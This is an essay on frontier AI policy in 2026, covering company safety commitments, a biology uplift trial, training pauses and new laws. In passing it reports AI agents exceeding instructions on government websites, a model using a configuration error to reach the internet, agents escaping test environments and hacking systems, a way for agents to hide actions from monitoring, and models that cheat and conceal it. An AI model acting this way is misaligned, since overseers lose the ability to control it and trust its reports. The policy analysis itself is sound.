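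Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its leading rivals have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The acceleration test requires, among other things, that the pace of progress in AI's overall abilities has doubled or soon will, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

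METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. If METR was measuring the same thing, the threshold falls within its plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anthropic both defines the threshold and decides whether its own model meets it. The company revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July as evidence came in, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

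In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. The reports include some models that only its staff use. Anthropic also publishes a separate roadmap of non-binding safety goals. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review, or if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework".

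They are nevertheless more positive about the new policy than they were at first. The old promise already let Anthropic continue if a rival went ahead without similar safeguards, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could lead to expensive safeguards or a halt. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

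The new policy is probably a more honest description of what Anthropic would do, and people who trusted the old one have a reasonable complaint. A commitment that a company can rewrite helps it plan and get staff to build safeguards, but gives outsiders only a weak guarantee.

A company may relax a safety rule for reasons other than competition. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once models showed an early ability to copy themselves and operate alone. In 2024 the company decided that models at that level did not need those safeguards, so it made the threshold a trigger for more testing instead. A threshold set early can raise a false alarm, and keeping it just to appear consistent would waste effort. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is the real reason, because a company that simply wanted to release its product would give much the same explanation.

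### Claude Opus 4 and the trial with 153 novices

The best-documented use of an if-then commitment is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards to keep it from helping with biological weapons. Under these safeguards, which the company calls ASL-3, filters check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material, with exemptions for trusted researchers. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and it has tightened security against theft of the model.

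The trial of laboratory novices that surprised forecasters began a month later and tested the same concern directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the Internet without AI and 77 to use the Internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models included the Opus 4 series, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning their group.

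Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants got goals but no instructions. They chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt the tasks as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

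AI did not help more people complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

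The participants' records suggest why AI helped with some tasks and not others. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

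The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rate without AI was 6.6%. Doubling the odds would have raised that to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that size. Pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success, but it probably didn't increase that chance tenfold.

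The trial had other limits. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine all the steps, so their work was easier than a real attacker's. But real attackers might also have advantages that the participants lacked, such as more than eight weeks to work, a team, newer models or better software.

### Was the precaution premature?

The results appeared in February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and stronger models were available by then. Waiting for this evidence would have meant holding Opus 4 back for a long time. Anthropic complains of this kind of delay in such studies generally. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high.

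The filters probably prevented little harm from complete novices in 2025, since even unfiltered models gave them only modest help. But the filters were not premature, because Anthropic had to decide before it knew the trial's result, the possible harm was very large, and the company could easily have removed them. It also gained a system that it has since improved and kept for later models. The trial tested only models from mid-2025, so it is not a good reason to remove the filters now.

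The protections seem to have imposed a bearable burden. Anthropic says it put them in place at "reasonable costs" to its operations. That does not include the burden on users, such as a biologist whose legitimate question the filter blocks, although exemptions for trusted researchers reduce this problem. The same evidence would not have justified keeping Opus 4 off the market for nine months, because every user would have gone without a useful model over a danger that the trial could neither confirm nor exclude.

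### Restricted release

A developer can also limit who gets a model first. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages mainly to watch for misuse. Restricting the release of a model that is good at hacking is also meant to give software maintainers time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar model. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, as Parekh reports in *AI* (2026). Holding back a model like Mythos might give defenders about half a year, given how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity.

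As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a new model can find 1,000 weaknesses in common software, and defenders can use it six months before attackers have anything similar. If defenders fix a fifth of the remaining weaknesses each month, about 260 are left when the attackers catch up. But if each fix takes two months to reach users, only the first four months of fixes will have arrived by then, and users will still be exposed to about 410 weaknesses. Delivering fixes faster can therefore help as much as a longer head start.

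Software fixes can take months to reach users. In autumn 2026, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, while using AI agents to attack its own defenses. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), programmers had corrected the underlying error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so users remained exposed for months. Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

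Restricted release works less well against biological weapons, because a software update cannot protect people from a pathogen. A head start of six months would help only if governments or companies used it for something like DNA screening or vaccine development. Restricted release also lets the developer choose who gets protected first, and volunteers who maintain small but important programs may be less likely to get access than large technology firms.

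Giving a model only to a developer's own staff can reveal dangers that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. The small trial was useful, but limiting access does not contain every danger, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

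### Did OpenAI and Anthropic really stop training?

After the Hugging Face break-in, Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused "frontier training efforts" and moved resources to safety. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, later described this episode as a halt to the development of OpenAI's models.

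OpenAI's own account is narrower. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. Smaller training runs and tests continued, so OpenAI was "slowing down" rather than "halting development."

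OpenAI also faced a test of its if-then commitment that month. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. For Critical ability, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

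OpenAI can answer that it had not established that Astra was at the Critical level, and that the new security rules were the safeguards it had promised to specify. But Anthropic had applied its stronger protections to Opus 4 in full because of the same kind of doubt. OpenAI also wrote the missing rules only after it had a model that might need them, when strict rules would delay its own work. That is a good reason to have someone else approve such rules beforehand.

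OpenAI reports that the measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Many of the tasks involving Astra were still paused in mid-August while staff moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI paused training again in late September. Condon reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Reuters later attributed the pause instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the Internet. OpenAI said it resumed training on October 1, so the second pause lasted about a week. During the pause, the company had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found.

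Outside evaluators' findings are a reason not to rely on OpenAI's account alone. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

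Anthropic also paused some advanced training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It did so even though it had dropped its promise to pause about six months earlier. OpenAI's response to Astra shows that a written promise does not guarantee a full stop. These pauses mostly followed incidents, so they were more a quick response to a warning than early action.

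Two-week pauses also give little evidence about whether a company can stop alone for longer without falling behind. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company that pauses for two weeks misses about half a point of progress, which it can probably make up. In a six-month pause it would miss about seven points, more than the lead that Claude Fable 5.2 had over the previous best model in November 2026. Anthropic's argument that a careful company would fall behind concerns pauses of that length, and no leading developer has yet tried one.

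## What can governments do before they know what to regulate?

Governments can prepare for AI risks before they know which rules they will need. They can hire experts, test models, plan for emergencies, strengthen defenses that would help whatever the cause of harm, and require developers to share information. The three American state laws on frontier AI are mostly for gathering information. The European Union can also keep a model off its market. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to limit how soon companies may use a new model to build a stronger one.

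### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for preparing now and deciding later. The two legal researchers advise governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that developers will build "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
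- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight will take years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, but even fairly cautious forecasters, such as the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, nearly accept it.

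The fourth assumption makes preparation urgent. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. Officials who wait until the danger is unmistakable will probably finish preparing too late for a measured response. They may then regulate clumsily, which would hurt companies without protecting the public. Winter and Bullock therefore think preparation is in the companies' interest too.

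They reject the strong version of the precautionary principle. They make the familiar objection that regulation can also do harm, and add that limits in democracies might not reduce the total danger if authoritarian states carried on. They also argue that AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They object less to the version that weighs costs against benefits. Their rule of thumb is that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They admit that this is rough, and it is a weak guide to a technology that they assume may have few precedents.

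They also reject detailed rules based on predictions, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and find it hard to abandon rules they have adopted. One of their examples is the 1992 law on digital tape recorders.

### Reports, incidents and whistleblowers

A government can require a company to publish information or to report it confidentially to an agency. Publication lets independent researchers check the company's reasoning, but the company has to leave out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. A confidential report can include those details, though only officials will see them.

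The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report confidentially to the Commerce Department on their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. That description omits the work behind each email, but frontier developers already do most of it. The companies asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea. The government eventually dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

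A law of this kind takes about a year to produce its first reports. According to AGORA's *California SB 53*, a legislator proposed the bill in January 2025, and it became law that September and took effect in January 2026. Officials then need several rounds of reports before they can see a trend.

Governments may have a further reason to start early, because information about how models misbehave could become harder to get. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on a federal bill, argues that today's misaligned models are "loud", because they cheat and hide it badly. Developers can train only against the misbehavior they detect, so over time they will tend to produce models that misbehave more quietly. The essay does not measure this trend, but its argument fits the evidence that models increasingly recognize tests.

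Rules that require companies to report incidents are most useful if they also cover near misses, which are more common than disasters. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not count as a critical incident under the state laws, so a similar case could still go unreported. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI by the end of August 2026. At most seven, or fewer than 30%, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed confidential systems.

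Whistleblower protection helps governments learn what a company would rather not report. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has only California's general protection, which covers reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous release may be legal. Winter and Bullock point out that Anthropic could probably have legally released its Mythos model without warning, even though the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. They support a bipartisan federal bill that would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to an agency. Such protection works from the day the law takes effect, if the agency employs someone who can understand the report.

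### Expert staff and testing bodies

Winter and Bullock see hiring as the most important part of preparation. AI companies can pay many times what a government can, and government hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest higher pay, simpler contracts and a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Bullock (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

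The British example shows that a determined government can begin testing models within a year. It takes longer to build a system in which test results can determine whether a company may release a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that most of what such a system needs "has yet to be built", including agreed thresholds and organizations able to assess models against them.

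A testing body gathers evidence, but if it can block a release, it also restricts companies. AI companies disagree about whether it should have that power. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want independent tests before release. Anthropic's Amodei would let a federal agency block a model that fails, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not stop a release.

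The US government has so far chosen voluntary tests. Bullock describes a 2026 executive order, issued after Anthropic announced Mythos, under which the National Security Agency would test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. Companies can decline voluntary tests, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute.

### Emergency plans and emergency powers

An emergency plan sets out who makes decisions, which experts they call and how they contact AI companies. Officials can write one in months and rehearse it in a day or two. Qiao and colleagues found particularly clear gaps in emergency response and in exercises involving more than one country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

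Emergency powers go further by letting officials compel a company to act. Winter and Bullock leave them off their list because a government could use the same power to stop a dangerous model or to punish a company it dislikes. Their example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. They think officials punished the company for lawful positions in a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to take the same steps that these officials took or threatened, such as forcing a company to alter a model.

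This is a fair reason for caution, but a government could follow all their advice, learn that a model was dangerous and still have no legal way to stop it. Legislators could instead create a narrow emergency power that ends after a few weeks unless a court extends it, though they would still have to define an emergency. *The FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill from July 2026, defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves the term's meaning almost entirely to the judgment of officials.

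### Rules that change or expire

Legislators can also make rules easier to correct, for example by letting an agency decide which models a law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, but California would have needed a new law. But voters have less control over an agency, and small companies lose the assurance that a fixed threshold gives them.

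Governments can also set dates for reviewing their rules. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies using AI do this every three or six months. Between reviews, certain events, such as a pattern of incidents, would automatically trigger stricter controls. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and reviews this frequent would need staff that many public bodies don't have.

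An expiry date is stronger than a review because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. A temporary restriction is then less likely to keep a safe system off the market permanently. But a useful rule is also more likely to lapse, especially in the United States, where Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Expiry dates also matter for laws that prevent regulation. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, originally set to last ten years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June 2026 draft would have blocked such laws for three years. In exchange, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and reports, tell CAISI about accidents and accept audits. *Congress moves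 at tech pace* warns that under the later FRONTIER Act, a court could strike down the federal duties and leave the block on state laws in place permanently. Winter and Bullock propose setting federal rules first and then overriding only the state laws that conflict with them.

### Resilience

Resilience is society's ability to withstand a harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better protected against criminals, AI agents that exceed their instructions, and ordinary software failures, and it can prepare this way without predicting which will come first.

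This makes resilience easier to support than most measures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disease surveillance network costs $500 million a year and would save $50 billion in any serious epidemic. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a natural epidemic is 2%, and that AI adds 0.2 percentage points. The network would then save an average of $1.1 billion a year. Natural epidemics account for $1 billion of that, so even someone who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary should want to build the network.

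Winter and Bullock mention a related idea from Vitalik Buterin, a pioneer of digital currencies, who wants to speed up technologies that favor defenders. It can be hard to tell which technologies do this, because a model that finds software flaws can help either side. Defenders may also have a lot of repair work to do. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

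Some defenses, such as backups, are quick to put in place, but others take decades. Companies developed the first COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, but only because researchers had worked on the underlying methods since the 1990s. Resilience also offers little protection against a system that adapts faster than its defenders can, and it does not obviously help with harms that people barely notice, such as a gradual dependence on AI companions.

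### Are these measures nearly free, and worth any price?

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place negligible burdens on AI companies. This is convincing for measures that taxpayers would mostly fund, such as hiring experts, and for reports that companies could assemble from work they already do. The large developers that these laws cover can easily afford whistleblower protection.

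The claim is weaker for audits, which Winter and Bullock concede are somewhat more burdensome, and for compulsory tests that delay a release. Security can also be expensive, as OpenAI found with its new monitoring. Winter and Bullock avoid imposing such costs directly by proposing voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal grants and contracts. A company that depends on those contracts would have little choice but to meet the standards.

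Preparation also creates an indirect burden, because a government that can regulate may be more likely to do so. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving officials a hammer and hoping they don't start seeing nails. They rely on elected politicians to oversee agencies, but Bullock admits he cannot promise that no agency will abuse its new powers.

Their second, bolder claim is that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, the 5% chance that it helps would justify it a thousand times over.

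This assumes a very large payoff. If a program costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working, it breaks even when success is worth $20 billion. To justify the cost a thousand times over, success would have to be worth $20 trillion, about two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. Preventing a global catastrophe might be worth that much, but one more reporting rule probably isn't, even if it helps a little. Each extra dollar also buys less when there are few experts to hire. Political effort is even scarcer than money, since a legislature that passes 27 bills in a year has to leave out many good ones.

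Their recommendations do not depend on this claim, because governments currently spend so little on preparation that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support spending much more.

### The laws in December 2026

The preparation that has become law is mostly rules for gathering evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template.

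| Law | Status | Parts that gather evidence | Parts that restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and reports; risk assessments for the state; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent; whistleblower protection | No ban on building or releasing a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No ban on building or releasing a model |
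| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; audits begin in 2028 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if harm is imminent; summaries of risks from internal use; whistleblower protection; yearly independent audits | No ban on building or releasing a model |
| EU AI Act | European Commission's powers began on August 2, 2026 | Safety frameworks and model reports; evaluations of models by the Commission | The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market |

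California's law is much lighter than the bill its governor vetoed. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* notes that the law requires no shutdown mechanism and no fixed set of tests. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as a way to build an evidence base for later regulation without halting the technology's development. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) examines whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. These views are compatible, because a law can inform later decisions well and still do little to prevent a disaster in the meantime.

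SB 53 restricts companies indirectly. A developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, so its promise to hold back a dangerous model can become a legal duty. But the developer can rewrite the framework, and because its promises can become binding, it has a reason to promise less.

New York's law is similar. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation.

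Illinois goes further by requiring audits of what companies report, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls a move from self-reporting to independent verification. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries are valuable because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before the models were released. The audits start about eighteen months after the governor signed the law, which gives auditors time to develop their methods but is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

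The European Union has the strongest powers. Under a Code of Practice, developers write a detailed safety framework and a report on each model, which they sometimes have to send to the Commission's AI Office. Since August the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million. Illinois could fine the same company at most $3 million for a repeated violation (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

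The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such tests because of an exemption for research. If they are right, the strongest law in force would not apply during testing, when the best-documented break-ins happened.

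### Amodei's proposed waiting period

Information and expert staff make it easier to restrict AI sensibly, but Winter and Bullock do not say what evidence should lead a government to restrict it. Amodei thinks the evidence is already sufficient for some limits. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, prompted by AI's growing role in improving AI and by the Hugging Face break-in, he warned that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. People will be able to check that forecast by September 2027.

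Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. His case for slowing down therefore depends on safety research being productive.

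In November Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company. These three parts would gather evidence, while the other two, a speed limit on self-improvement and a broader effort to pace AI development, would restrict companies. He would also let the government block the release or even the training of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

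The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Suppose a company finished a much stronger model on March 1. It could sell the model immediately, but its researchers could not use it to improve future frontier models until some time between April 30 and May 30. The model's ability would trigger the wait, even without evidence of harm. Customers would lose little at first, though later models would reach them more slowly.

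Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Constantin reports that the company has also postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. No incident prompted the delay, so it is a clearer case of early action than the pauses that followed the break-ins.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these steps would gain. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research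 continues in the meantime. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", but he is measuring them against a rival's lead.

These medians come from one group's model and are highly uncertain. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the 60- to 90-day wait would apply to every small improvement. A law that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities" might let a company avoid the wait by advancing in small steps.

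The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that models might need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability. Six such waits would add at most twelve weeks. The wait is easier to defend as a way for Anthropic to find out whether such a rule works in practice.

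OpenAI's leaders made a less specific proposal on the same day. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time.

### The AI Futures Project's stricter options

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Lifland argues that making advanced AI safe will probably take many years and that America's lead over China is far shorter, so a slowdown in the United States alone cannot provide enough time. He would pause research that improves AI as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might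 then build powerful AI first.

The group's August proposals begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. The proposals also include minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety work, and a cap on the models that companies may use for AI research. Lifland and colleagues think the government could order the pause today with little setup, but that preparation would make any slowdown cheaper and more effective. Winter and Bullock oppose such limits but want much of the same preparation.

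The most ambitious option is to set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors enforce it. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a risk to humanity's survival of less than 1% a month. Even a company that stayed just under that limit would create a total risk of about 11% over a year, because 0.99 to the power of 12 is about 0.89. Assessors also have no agreed way to measure such a risk. Lifland and colleagues still think this would be the best system if governments could run it well, but they also consider it the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

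### How could anyone check compliance?

Amodei's main answer is to embed evaluators in AI companies, giving outsiders roughly the same access as employees. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. He wants the law to guarantee evaluators' access because companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily.

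To enforce a pause, they would look for large training runs, which use so much computing power that they are hard to hide from someone inside the company. To enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety research, they would check how the company divided its machines' time. Deciding what counts as safety research is harder, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Lifland and colleagues would avoid that judgment by making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share, so that secretly using it to get ahead would be pointless. Officials would also track the models' abilities with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and tighten the shares if progress remained too fast.

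A waiting period is harder to check. Evaluators would need records of which model did which work, and would have to decide whether that work helped build a stronger model. Amodei points out that companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, so there is no obvious way to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in a program that both the sales staff and the researchers use. A total pause would avoid many of these disputes, but it would also forbid much more.

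Evaluators need technical skill, and companies need systems that record how their staff use each model. Both take time to develop. A government that might want a waiting period in 2027 has reason to start training evaluators and setting standards for those records now, before it decides whether to impose one.

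## When is early action premature?

Early action is premature when people commit to a measure before they know enough to target it well, and cannot easily correct it afterward. Critics of early AI policy have five general reasons to expect this: legislators may regulate the wrong thing, the public may lose benefits, nobody knows how likely a disaster is, leading companies may shape the rules, and rivals may carry on regardless. These objections are strong against many restrictions but much weaker against preparation, and few of them apply to discussion.

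### Rules aimed at the wrong target

A legislature that writes detailed rules for a new technology has to guess which form of it will matter. If it guesses wrong, companies pay to comply with rules that miss the danger, and the rules may be hard to repeal. Critics often point to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which left out general-purpose models.

The 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once, as Coulter and Mukherjee reported for Reuters in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. *A law for foundation models*, an article on an OECD website, attributes this gap to the Commission's use of a product-safety approach that had worked well for toasters and toys, which have stable designs and narrow purposes. General-purpose models were still niche when officials prepared the law in 2019 and 2020.

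*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) gives the best reply. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the later rules, so he is not neutral, but the dates he gives matter. The institute and others warned about the gap in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared. EU member states began discussing whether to treat general-purpose AI separately that November, and by late 2022 they had agreed that its providers should have some duties. The European Parliament proposed a tiered system in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version in December.

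ChatGPT mainly added urgency. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the work in Parliament, told reporters that it quickly ended any doubt about whether such rules were needed, according to Courthouse News. Early discussion had therefore exposed the gap in the law before ChatGPT came out and made it widely known.

The Act has since changed again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announced final approval in June 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first of the delayed rules had been due to apply.

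| Part of the AI Act | Origin | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Added during negotiations in 2022 and 2023 | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Commission's 2021 proposal | Delayed from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 |
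| Rules for high-risk systems built into products, such as toys and elevators | Commission's 2021 proposal | Delayed to August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent | Added in 2026 | Applies from December 2026 |

The rules that legislators added late are in force, but companies will not have to follow the main rules from the original draft until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the stated reason for the delay was that the EU had set a date for the restriction before the standards telling companies how to comply were ready. Poor foresight cannot explain the delay, because biased hiring software was a known problem in 2021.

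The general-purpose rules avoided some of this trouble because legislators left the details to a Code of Practice, which officials can revise without reopening the law. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) agrees that such mechanisms partly future-proof the Act, but points out that these rules cover "models" and not AI systems in general. A company may therefore make a system more dangerous by improving the software around its model, without changing anything the law measures.

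The Act was also not locked in, since EU institutions amended it in about eight months. But a delay is an easy change, because nearly all the companies that would have to comply welcome it. Removing an outdated duty will probably be harder once those companies have hired compliance staff and paid auditors.

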